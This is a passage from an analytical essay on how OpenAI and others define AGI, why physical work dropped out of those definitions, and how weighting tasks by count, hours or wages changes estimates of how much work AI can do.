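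Brockman didn't claim that Astra met the charter's definition, and OpenAI published little evidence that it did. Tech Trenches, a newsletter, noticed that the launch materials had no score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval was the closest thing OpenAI had to a test of its definition, but a high score wouldn't have shown that Astra met it, because GDPval uses short, one-off tasks and jobs last for months.

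Press coverage added more versions. The Next Web gave OpenAI's definition as the 2023 phrase. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that can do "all economically valuable work" at least as well as humans. The charter requires AI to outperform humans at "most" such work. Fortune's 2025 report kept "most" but added "cognitive", which excludes physical work. Each of these small wording changes moves the threshold.

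Altman was less enthusiastic about the term, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before the launch. He also said there that declaring AGI would have no significance, and that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. At a preview, he told customers he expected Astra to invent new things that mattered. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him calling that "a very AGI-like thing".

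### Astra under each version

OpenAI's different versions of the threshold give different answers for the same model.

| Version | Who decides | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter (2018) | Not stated | Not shown, because OpenAI published no comparison covering most paid work |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (2023) | Not stated | Depends on which tasks and which people |
| Reported profit test (2023 contract) | Not reported | Depends on the profits it could generate |
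| Five levels (2024) | OpenAI | No answer, because AGI isn't on the scale |
| Expert panel (October 2025) | OpenAI, then the panel | No, without a formal declaration to verify |
| "AGI era" (September 2026) | Each reader | Yes, in Brockman's opinion |

On the five-level scale, Astra seems to reach at least Level 3, since it can operate software by itself. It arguably reaches Level 4 too, because it helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. Nothing in the launch showed it doing the work of a whole organization, which is Level 5.

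The answer is least stable under the 2023 phrase, "generally smarter than humans." Astra is far better than most people at mathematics, but Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was very confident it would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Walsh and Brockman could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether Astra meets that description.

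The profit test can classify two identical models differently. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that outperforms people at nearly all paid work, and a competitor then gives away an equally good one for free. OpenAI's system would still be AGI under the charter, but it might never be able to generate $100 billion in profits, which it could easily do without the competitor.

### Money or vagueness

Several critics attribute these changes to OpenAI's interests. The AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) calls the concept of AGI a "lodestar" for AI companies' business models. Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Siegler calls AGI a marketing term that OpenAI now has no reason to avoid.

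A simpler explanation is that the term was too vague to use in a contract. Willison argues that the charter's wording is too loose to decide when a company loses its rights. OpenAI and Microsoft similarly said the April amendment would bring simplicity and "greater predictability", but companies tend to say that about any new contract, so the terms are better evidence. The reported profit test replaced a judgment about intelligence with a sum of money. The October agreement set a date after which Microsoft's research rights would end even without AGI, and it limited how much computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI itself with OpenAI's technology. In April a date and a cap replaced the AGI condition on payments. All of these are easier to check than whether a machine outperforms humans at most valuable work.

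The plainer explanation is therefore enough for the contract, although it doesn't rule out self-interest. Vague wording causes the most trouble when the parties want different readings, and under the old terms OpenAI could gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one.

The contract doesn't explain Brockman's welcome, and the incentive explanation is more useful here. In 2025, a loose claim that AGI had arrived could have started a legal fight with Microsoft, but by September 2026 it carried no such risk and might have helped sell a product. The order of events is consistent with that explanation, but also with Brockman simply being impressed by the model and saying so.

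Earlier remarks by OpenAI's leaders make it less convincing that they used the word "AGI" mainly for contractual advantage, since that motive would have given them good reason to talk AGI up while the clause was in force. Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that autumn Fortune (2025) quoted Brockman describing AGI as a "continuous process". They may have been trying to reassure Microsoft during the negotiations, which would also have been self-interested. But if self-interest can explain both playing AGI down in 2025 and announcing its "era" in 2026, neither is much evidence of self-interest.

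## How physical work was left out

Early predictions of general AI included manual work. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Five years later another founder, Marvin Minsky, expected a machine with an average person's general intelligence by 1978 at the latest. As Mitchell recounts in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), Minsky thought the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and get into a fight.

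The coffee test, which people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is just as physical. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* says the test requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Nilsson's employment test covered manual jobs too. A machine could meet most current definitions of AGI without doing any physical work.

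### Mitchell's explanation

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people dropped physical work from the definition of AGI because progress in robotics was disappointing. Researchers learned that a program that wins at chess is much easier to build than a robot that folds laundry, so they limited the definition to cognitive tasks. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this difference in difficulty in 1988, and it is now known as Moravec's paradox. Computers easily do long calculations that people find hard, but a robot can fail to turn a doorknob, which is easy for a small child.

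Mitchell told Scientific American that the definition of AGI narrowed in two steps, first to mastery of cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a third step, in which AI has to do only most of the "economically valuable" tasks that people do at a computer, such as writing code.

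The first step, to cognitive tasks, excludes physical work such as greasing a car. The second, to tasks done on a computer, also excludes thinking that depends on being physically present, such as a nurse noticing that a patient looks worse than they did an hour ago.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the cognitive wording to 2001, when Legg and Goertzel were popularizing "AGI" as a name for a machine that could do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Legg co-wrote the paper, so this is partly his own recollection. If it's right, computer scientists left physical work out of AGI almost as soon as they took up the term, and Simon and Minsky were describing an older goal that didn't have the name yet. The restriction would also have come long before language models, so nobody could have invented it to flatter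 them. That motive is easier to suspect in the further narrowing to computer work, because it matches what language models can do.

Some tests of AGI do include physical work. In 2022 Marcus proposed five tests, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus still requires a robot. But Marcus also co-wrote the ten-domain definition of 2025, which leaves out motor skills, so even one person's threshold can drop physical work within three years.

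### One plumber under seven definitions

A plumber works out what is wrong and then fixes it. Definitions of AGI treat these two parts of the job differently.

| Definition | Scope wording | Working out what's wrong | Fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky (1970) | Tasks such as "grease a car" | Included | Included |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | "Most economically valuable work" | Probably included | Unclear |
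| Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, quoted by Mitchell | "Pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Included | Excluded |
| Morris and colleagues | "Wide range of non-physical tasks" | Probably included | Excluded |
| TED-AI (Greenblatt) | Tasks "doable via remote work" | Included if a plumber could do it by video | Excluded |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "Core cognitive capabilities rather than physical abilities" | Excluded, as specialized job knowledge | Excluded |
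| Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* | Work that people could do remotely, or that "is done by the human brain" | Included | The mental part is included |

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind justify their wording on practical grounds, saying that physical abilities seem to lag behind the others. They say physical skill makes a system more general but isn't a "necessary prerequisite" for AGI. They concede that a machine might need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), keeps the same scope because it starts from a classification of human cognition.

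Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical work on principle, because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors", meaning the parts that move and sense. But motor skill also depends on the mind. Two people with equally good hands can differ greatly in how well they tie a surgical knot, and most of that difference is in their brains.

Davidson's definition takes this into account. For a plumber, the *Takeoff speeds report* counts as cognitive the work of processing the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding "what specific actions to take second by second". That covers almost everything in the job except the physical effort, so an AI could meet this definition while a person carried out its instructions. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) report in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* that one of them has already repaired household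 plumbing roughly this way, using photographs and advice from Claude in place of a plumber. Davidson and Greenblatt both use cognitive definitions, but Davidson's covers much more of the economy.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's charter leaves out physical work. Mitchell reads the word "most" as excluding physical tasks that robots probably won't manage for some time. Morris and colleagues also doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because it shut down its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what the charter meant, since the division was still running when the charter was written in 2018. Mitchell's reading is easier to check, because "most" can leave out all physical work only if non-physical work makes up more than half of the total.

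### How much work people can do remotely

The best-known estimate comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when economists wanted to know how much of the economy could keep going under lockdown. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O*NET's surveys of working conditions to rule out any occupation with an obvious obstacle to remote work, such as working outdoors every day or operating vehicles. They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages. All computer and mathematical jobs qualified, compared with 5% of jobs for health practitioners and technicians, and none in construction.

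Dingel and Neiman call 37% an upper bound because they ignored many things that make working from home difficult without ruling it out. For example, they counted 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, and counting them as unable to would lower the total by about six percentage points. When they rated each occupation by their own judgment, they got 32% of jobs and 42% of wages. They also cite a survey in which the median worker thought 6% of their own job was feasible from home.

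Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and it labeled 34% of them remote. Only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and 18% had all of their top three labeled remote.

The 34% is a share of tasks, while Dingel and Neiman's 37% is a share of jobs. The comparable figure is the 13%, which is about a third as large as theirs. Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to the estimates' different purposes. During the pandemic, people accepted remote versions of work that they would normally want in person, such as a school lesson or a doctor's appointment. Epoch AI wanted to know which tasks an AI agent controlling a computer might soon do, and a lesson that works tolerably over video in an emergency isn't a good guide to that.

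The estimates also differ because they use different counting rules. Dingel and Neiman assumed that people could do a job from home unless something clearly prevented it, whereas Epoch AI's count excludes an occupation if even one of its top five tasks must be done in person. If remote tasks were scattered at random, the chance that all five were remote would be 0.34 to the fifth power, or less than 0.5%. The actual figure is 13%, which shows that remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. Even so, most remote tasks belong to jobs that also have important in-person ones. Dingel and Neiman also weighted occupations by how many people work in them.

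Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga measured working time instead. They split O*NET's tasks into smaller activities and had three language models classify each one. By their count, 48.9% of US working time is purely digital. Another 14.8% involves sensing or moving through a physical place without handling objects, and the remaining 36.3% requires handling objects. Splitting the tasks is probably one reason the digital share is so high. For example, O*NET lists "Diagnose and repair heating systems" as a single task, but the diagnosis can be digital even though the repair is physical.

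These figures are all American, and excluding physical work leaves out a larger share of jobs in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman estimate that fewer than 25% of jobs in Mexico and Turkey could be done from home, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. They cite a study of ten developing economies that found shares between 5% and 23%.

### "Most" before and after the exclusion

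Suppose "most" means more than half, and an AI can do every remote task in the American economy but nothing else. The middle column below shows what share of all work it could do. The last column shows the same share for a weaker AI that can do only 60% of the remote work.

| What is counted | Remote or digital share | 60% of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with all top five tasks remote (Epoch AI) | 13% | 8% |
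| Tasks (Epoch AI) | 34% | 20% |
| Jobs (Dingel and Neiman) | 37% | 22% |
| Wages (Dingel and Neiman) | 46% | 28% |
| Working time (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga) | 49% | 29% |

The stronger AI falls short of "most" work on every measure, though only narrowly on working time. Mitchell's reading of the charter therefore doesn't fit its literal wording. If all paid work counts, an AI that outperforms people at most valuable work has to do some of it in person.

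If the scope is remote work alone, the weaker AI passes because it can do 60% of remote tasks, which is more than half. That is 0.60 × 34%, or about 20%, of all tasks. An AI could pass with just over 17%, which is half of 34%. The weaker AI's developer could truthfully announce that it does "most economically valuable work that people can do remotely", but a headline that left out "that people can do remotely" would describe about three times as much work.

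Whether the AI can do more than half of the country's work, measured by working time, depends on what counts as physical. Borderline tasks that involve sensing and moving but no handling, such as a building inspector's walk-through, take up 14.8% of working time. If the AI can also do these, its share rises from 48.9% to 63.7%, and a machine with cameras and wheels but no hands could do most of the country's work.

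The remote share also varies by place. Dingel and Neiman put it at 51% of jobs and 66% of wages in the San Jose area, which includes much of Silicon Valley, and at 45% of jobs but 58% of wages in San Francisco. Many of the people who write about AGI live in these areas, where remote work is most economically valuable work, at least by pay. This may be part of why the narrower reading seems natural to them.

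### Why leave physical work out

The best argument for a remote-only threshold is that AI research is remote work. An AI needs no hands to write code and run experiments on other AI systems, so it could speed up its own development long before it could do physical work such as plumbing. If people waited for robots before declaring that AI had crossed an important threshold, the most important change might already have happened.

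The economic effects could also come early. Epoch AI estimates that automating remote work alone would at least double the US economy, even on conservative assumptions. A threshold that required physical work such as plumbing would not capture these effects, and the date it was reached would depend mostly on how fast engineers can build a good robot hand.

Another argument for leaving out physical work is that a person who can't move their arms is no less intelligent for it. This seems right, and it supports definitions about the mind, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. It gives less support to definitions about work, because someone who can't move their arms can't do most plumbing, and a forecast about jobs has to take that into account.

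Leaving out physical work would matter little if capable robots soon followed AI that could do most knowledge work, and the newsletter Second Thoughts argues that they would. It expects such AI to speed up the development of robotics software, and possibly hardware. Once capable robots seemed within reach, expected profits would attract heavy investment. The newsletter admits that "this is all handwaving". A reader objected that more than a quarter of US GDP comes from industries that rely heavily on physical labor, so the omission matters a great deal if robots don't arrive within a few years.

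### Why the exclusion can mislead

Because the name AGI has stayed the same while its definition has narrowed, someone who hears that AGI has arrived may well picture something like Minsky's machine. On Science Friday's *'Artificial General Intelligence' Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), Mitchell pointed out that ChatGPT wasn't going to fix anyone's plumbing or reroof their house, and that OpenAI's idea of AGI didn't include such work. Mitchell also predicted that people would try to redefine AGI "into existence" because the term had become so prestigious. Twenty months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" at the launch of a model that couldn't do plumbing or roofing.

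Another objection is that thinking may not separate cleanly from having a body. Mitchell notes that many researchers who study biological intelligence doubt that it does, since important parts of human intelligence grow out of physical and emotional experience. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2024, because AI has since proved famous theorems and learned unfamiliar games without a body. A lot of difficult thinking therefore doesn't require a body, but a body may still be necessary for the kind of understanding that a cook or a nurse has.

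Neither objection shows that a remote-only threshold is a bad one to forecast, but both suggest that its name should show what it leaves out. Currently, the threshold that includes physical work gets the qualifier instead. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "Physical AGI" for a machine that can act effectively across different tasks, places and bodies, and can learn what it doesn't know, without anyone redesigning it for each task. That is close to what Simon and Minsky meant.

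### Robots in late 2026

Robots do well in surroundings that people have arranged for them. According to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit succeeds at 98% of its tasks in Amazon's operations, at an estimated cost of $10 to $12 an hour.

Homes are harder for robots. In September 2026 the company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never seen, on chores such as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished the whole chore in 56% of trials. If each chore succeeded or failed independently at that rate, a robot would complete three in a row about 18% of the time.

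Figure also tested a version of the model trained without the company's data on human behavior, and that version succeeded in 9% of trials. This result shows that much of the difficulty is in the software, which is the part of physical work that Davidson counts as cognitive and most other definitions leave out. It doesn't show how fast robots are improving, because the 9% isn't an earlier score.

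Robots are still inconsistent at fine handling. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a whole humanoid, including hands with many joints. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 40% of attempts to seal a ziplock bag. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a personal website that tracks progress toward AI at the level of an average human, reports these figures in an entry that puts that progress at 98%, although the average human can usually screw in a light bulb.

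Sales are growing quickly. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports an estimate from Counterpoint Research that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 38,000 in the year so far. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where a robot can be useful or entertaining without being able to do housework such as making a bed.

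People disagree about how soon that will change. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) expects humanoid robots to arrive sooner than most readers do, possibly in homes first. Poultney's *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (2026) reports that the co-president of Xpeng, a Chinese company that makes one, said in November that it would reach homes in one to two years. The analysts in Liao's *General-purpose home robots face sensing test* (2026) are more cautious. They think the market for general-purpose home robots is at an early stage and that its growth depends on whether robots can understand a constantly changing home and work in it reliably. Xpeng has a product to sell, and Figure's home trials support the analysts, although those trials were also run by a company that makes robots.

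Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga gave separate estimates for different kinds of manual work. In March 2026 they expected handling tasks in predictable settings, such as a fixed workstation, to be automated in three to five years. They expected automation to take seven to fifteen years in unpredictable settings, where most plumbing is done. They gave no date for work that combines movement, perception and handling under time pressure, where a five-second pause would cause failure.

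## How tasks are counted and weighted

Definitions of AGI that refer to "most" work rarely specify whether to count tasks, hours or pay, and the same AI can meet the definition by one measure but not by another.

Economists who study exposure, meaning how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up, have the same problem. They usually mark each task in O*NET as exposed or not, often by asking whether AI could halve the time it takes. They then need weights to combine the task ratings into a score for each job, and the job scores into a figure for the whole economy.

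### From tasks to a job

The simplest method is to count every task equally, as Epoch AI did when it found that 34% of tasks were remote. The result then depends on how the list divides work into tasks. Cutting hair and keeping records are both tasks for a barber. If O*NET's editors split record-keeping into three tasks, barbers would look more like office workers, even though their work would be the same.

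Studies often separate core tasks from supplemental ones. O*NET calls a task core if at least 67% of workers in the occupation say it is relevant and its average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which most later estimates build on, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks 0.5. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses the same ratio for job postings, giving double weight to tasks that need specialized skills. The ratio is a rule of thumb and a poor guide to how people spend their day. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues estimate in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (2026) that the core label explains only 1.3% of the variation in time spent on different tasks.

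Other researchers use the importance ratings themselves. O*NET asks workers to rate each task's importance from 1 to 5 but doesn't define "importance". *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses these ratings as weights and reports that the resulting scores correlate at 0.9995 with a plain average, so the weights make almost no difference. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) weights each task by 2 raised to the power of its rating, multiplied by the share of workers who say the task is relevant. A task rated 5 then counts 16 times as much as an equally relevant task rated 1, instead of 5 times. The paper bases this choice on an intuition that the five points cover a very wide range.

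Even a perfect importance rating wouldn't measure how much work a task involves. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilizing their instruments as highly important, but they probably spend much less time sterilizing. A professor may spend hours on email that matters little to the job.

Weighting tasks by frequency comes closer to measuring the amount of work. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) weights each task by how often workers do it. Clinical psychologists help clients set goals several times a day but advise private firms about once a year, so the first task counts for far more. The paper at one point calls this weighting by "task importance", but that is a different O*NET rating, which the Pew Research Center used in its 2023 study.

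*Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates each task's share of a job's labor input from how often workers do it. The paper converts O*NET's frequency categories into yearly counts, so that "daily" becomes 260 and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080. It then averages each task's counts over all workers in the occupation, including those who never do the task, and divides that average by the total for all the occupation's tasks.

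By this measure, the top three tasks account for 31% of an occupation's labor input on average, and the top five for 46%. The median occupation has 19 tasks, and if all had equal weight, three of them would make up only 16%. An AI that fails at the three biggest tasks in a typical job can therefore do at most about 69% of it.

Bouquet and Sheffi assume that every repetition of every task takes the same time, though a phone call and a data analysis clearly take different amounts of time. To test the assumption, they supposed that non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones. The original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the recalculated shares. When they supposed that non-routine tasks take five times as long, the figure fell to 56%.

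### Making the day add up

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, try to estimate the missing durations. They had first asked a language model how long each task takes, but the answers added up to more hours than people work. They now ask it only which of two tasks takes longer, and get the hours from arithmetic. The method has three steps:

1. They convert O*NET's frequency answers into the number of times a typical worker does each task per day, which we can call *f*. Government data on hours and weeks worked help with the tasks that people do less than daily.
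2. They show GPT-5.2 every pair of tasks in an occupation and ask which takes longer to do once. They discard ties, "can't tell" answers and answers the model gave with less than 70% probability, then combine the rest into a ranking.
3. They use a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution within a set of constraints, to find the hours *w* that each task takes once. The sum of *w* × *f* over all tasks must be 7 hours, and each task must take longer than the one ranked below it by some minimum margin.

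A task's time per day is then *w* × *f*. The budget is 7 hours because the researchers set aside one hour of an eight-hour day for breaks and work not on the O*NET list.

These constraints don't always give a single answer. A receptionist might have only two tasks, answering a call 20 times a day and writing a report once a day. Six-minute calls and a five-hour report fill seven hours, but so do 15-minute calls and a two-hour report. The program chooses the solution with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks, which here would leave no time for the calls. Real occupations have many more tasks, and the minimum margins between them allow much less variation. For 64% of occupations, no solution satisfied all the constraints, so the researchers had to drop some of the ranking, starting with the shortest tasks.

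To check how much the solution could vary, they searched for the one that differed most from the published solution while still fitting the constraints. The two differed by an average of 1.5 hours across all of an occupation's tasks, and by about 6 hours in the worst case. They also tried a rule that spreads time as evenly as the constraints allow, and their conclusions about exposure barely changed.

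The human check covered five occupations: human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives. Ten or eleven workers in each ranked their own tasks by duration. Kendall's tau between their combined ranking and the method's ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where 0.50 means that the two rankings put about three in four pairs of tasks in the same order. Individual workers agreed with their colleagues' combined ranking about as well as the method did. These results are encouraging, but the check tested the order of the tasks, not the hours they take, and all five occupations are office jobs.

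The estimates also correlate at 0.55 with time shares that Anthropic researchers got by asking a language model directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the 70% cutoff partly to improve that correlation, so it supports the estimates less than an independent check would.

Weighting by time changes some occupations a great deal. The middle column below uses Eloundou's core and supplemental weights.

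| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

Massage therapists write treatment plans, keep records and refer clients to other therapists. AI could speed up all of these tasks, but they take up little of the workday. Many of an actuary's tasks, by contrast, involve other people, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies, but actuaries spend most of their time calculating premiums and analyzing statistics, which AI could speed up.

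Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations drop out of the top 25 when tasks are weighted by time instead of by whether they are core or supplemental. Nine of the eleven are clerical or customer service jobs, and the occupations that replace them include actuaries, economists and statisticians. Bookkeeping clerks leave the list even though their score rises, because the scores of other occupations rise more. The 25 least exposed occupations stay the same.

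The two studies disagree about how well tasks can be weighted by frequency alone. Bouquet and Sheffi call frequency the dominant signal, since yearly counts range from 1 to 2,080 and durations probably vary much less. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find that ranking tasks by frequency is essentially uncorrelated with ranking them by time. The correlation is statistically significant in only 131 of 876 occupations, and there it is negative on average, so in those jobs the tasks people do most often tend to take up less of the day. Their program favors long tasks by design, which may exaggerate this pattern. Settling the disagreement would require timing people at work. Until then, "16% of time" is the less certain figure, though it answers a better question than "44% of tasks", which only describes how a rubric scored a list.

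### From jobs to the economy

The simplest way to combine job scores is to weight every occupation equally, but then actuaries count as much as cashiers. An occupation can instead count in proportion to its employment, measured in workers or hours, or to its wage bill, which is the total employers pay for that work.

Suppose an economy has two occupations. In one, 100 workers earn $20 an hour and AI can do 30% of their work. In the other, 50 workers earn $80 an hour and AI can do 70%. Everyone works the same hours.

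| | Lower-paid job | Higher-paid job | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work in each hour | 100 | 50 | 150 | |
| Hours AI can do | 30 | 35 | 65 | 43% |
| Wage bill in each hour | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | |
| Wage bill for work AI can do | $600 | $2,800 | $3,400 | 57% |

The AI can do most of the work by pay but less than half of it by hours, so two people could agree on every fact about this economy and still disagree about whether the AI meets a definition that requires "most economically valuable work". Giving each occupation equal weight would put the AI's share at exactly 50%. Counting the workers whose jobs the AI can mostly do would put it at 50 out of 150, or 33%.

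The gap between weighting tasks by hours and weighting them by pay equals the covariance between wages and the share of work AI can do, divided by the average wage. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise together. Here it is 5.33, and dividing that by the average wage of $40 gives 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The gap would be zero if AI were equally good at well-paid and badly paid work, and weighting by pay would give the lower number if AI were better at badly paid work.

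In the United States, AI exposure rises with pay. *AI and jobs* (2025) compares several measures of AI exposure and finds correlations with wages between 0.27 and 0.54. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) also finds that exposure rises with wages, but finds no clear relationship with the number of people in an occupation. Weighting occupations by their number of workers instead of counting them equally therefore needn't change total exposure much, but weighting by wages instead of workers usually raises it.

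In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) scored each occupation's exposure from 0 to 1, using Bouquet and Sheffi's task shares as weights. In the version that doesn't rely on usage data, average exposure was 0.13 for the lowest-paid fifth of workers and 0.49 for the highest-paid fifth.

Bouquet and Sheffi combined their task shares with 2024 census data and Eloundou's classification of tasks, providing a real counterpart to the invented economy.

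| Could a language model halve the time? | Share of labor input | Share of wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| No | 43% | 34% |
| Yes, with a chatbot alone | 15% | 15% |
| Yes, with software built on the model | 42% | 51% |

Exposed tasks make up 57% of labor input and 66% of the wage bill, so they are most of the work by either measure. Tasks that need extra software are a majority only when weighted by wages, at just over half of the wage bill but 42% of labor input. None of these figures is the share of work that AI can do alone, because a person still spends half the original time on a task when AI halves the time it takes.

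Instead of an average, many studies report how many workers are above some cutoff. This adds another arbitrary choice, which can greatly change the result. *Working with AI* estimates the share of workers with at least half of their importance-weighted tasks represented in Microsoft's chatbot data. That share is close to 0% if a task must make up 1% of chats to count, and close to 100% if it must make up only 0.01%. The paper concludes that such data are better for comparing occupations than for stating totals.

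Weights based on GDP are less common. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, tested AI systems on professional tasks from 44 occupations. They weighted each occupation by its sector's share of GDP and its own share of that sector's employment. They left wages out of the weights because they had already valued each task at the median wage multiplied by the time an expert needs, so weighting by the wage bill would have counted high pay twice. Sector GDP also includes profits, so an industry with few workers and expensive equipment gets more weight than its payroll alone would give it.

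The right weight depends on the question. Someone estimating how much employers might spend on AI needs the wage bill, while someone estimating how many people's working days could change needs hours or headcount. The word "valuable" in OpenAI's charter suggests pay, but many readers will think of people when they read "most work". Karnofsky's jobs-based definition of transformative AI accepts either most jobs or half of wages, so AI in the invented economy would meet it on wages alone. Any of these weights also needs a fixed year, because automation can change what a task is worth.

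### Work that the weights miss

O*NET describes occupations, so it leaves out work that people do for their own households. It includes a nanny's work but not the same work done by a parent for free. Bouquet and Sheffi's sample also leaves out unpaid family workers and anyone with no wages. Weighting tasks by wage bill counts any amount of unpaid work as zero. Weighting by hours could include it, which would change the result. Suppose the invented economy also has 50 people caring full time for relatives, and AI can do 10% of what they do. AI's share of hours falls from 43% to 35%, while its share of the wage bill stays at 57%.

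Coverage of paid work is also incomplete. O*NET collects frequency ratings for only about 12,500 of its tasks, and after quality checks Bouquet and Sheffi could use 11,775 of them, in 661 occupations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cover 876 of 1,016 occupations.

The mix of jobs varies widely between countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers, professionals, technicians and clerks hold 61% of jobs in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Farming accounts for 73% of jobs in Mozambique and 0.4% in the United States. An AI that could do all white-collar work and nothing else could therefore do most jobs in the United States but very few in Mozambique.

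Weighting jobs by pay changes the comparison again. White-collar workers earn 74% of all wages in the United States and 30% in India, where that is more than double their share of jobs. Using a worldwide wage bill would also give rich countries extra weight. After adjusting for local prices, the average white-collar wage is $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India, so a month of white-collar work in the United States would count about four and a half times as much as a month in India.

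Murugan and colleagues combine employment data from 141 countries with a single set of exposure scores for occupations, assuming that an occupation is equally exposed everywhere. The scores come from a study that started with a Polish list of 29,753 tasks, so they avoid the American list but still depend on one country's description of work. Luxembourg, the most exposed country, scores 2.6 times as high as Burundi, the least exposed. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) finds a far wider range, from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. It covers older kinds of automation as well as AI, and it can count a task as exposed in a rich country but not in a poor one. That seems more realistic for a task like bookkeeping, which may be done on paper in one place and in a database in another. Murugan and colleagues have no figure for China because the employment data they needed weren't available,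 so any world total from their method would omit one of the largest economies.

Some parts of a job are hard to write down as tasks, such as a secretary's knowledge of which callers can wait and which will be offended. Task lists are likely to omit such work, which then gets no weight. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that O*NET isn't a full census of what people do at work and is slow to add new tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) argues that the most cited scores have several such limits, which make one another worse: they use an American list, treat tasks separately and focus on outputs that someone can check. Leaving out work that is hard to describe probably overstates how much of a job AI can do, since work that is easy to describe is often easier to automate. Nobody knows by how much, because the missing work isn't in the data.

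Finally, the wage bill measures what employers pay, which can be very different from how much the work matters. Bouquet and Sheffi note that wages reflect "productivity, rents, sorting, and institutions" ("rents" are pay above what a worker would need to take the job). If the 100 lower-paid workers in the invented economy are home care aides and the 50 higher-paid ones are tax advisers, the wage bill counts one hour of tax advice as much as four hours of care. Few people would defend that as a measure of social value. Weighting by hours avoids this problem, but it counts an hour of surgery the same as an hour of telemarketing, which is also hard to defend.

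## How researchers decide that AI can do a task

Weighting tasks by hours or pay is useful only after someone has decided which tasks AI can do, and researchers decide that in different ways. Some read a description of a task and judge whether AI could speed it up. Others give AI samples of real work, or a whole commissioned project, and ask people to grade the result. A few look at what people already use AI for. Headline figures for the United States range from about 1% of jobs to 57% of working hours, mostly because the researchers are answering different questions.

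### Judging from a description

The halving rule behind many exposure estimates comes from the 2023 rubric by Eloundou and colleagues. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, and indirectly exposed if halving the time would also require extra software, such as a tool that searches a company's files. People and GPT-4 rated the tasks, but nobody carried them out. The human raters knew language models much better than they knew most of the occupations.

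The two headline findings from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings were that about 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed. A writer could quote the first figure to alarm readers or the second to calm them.

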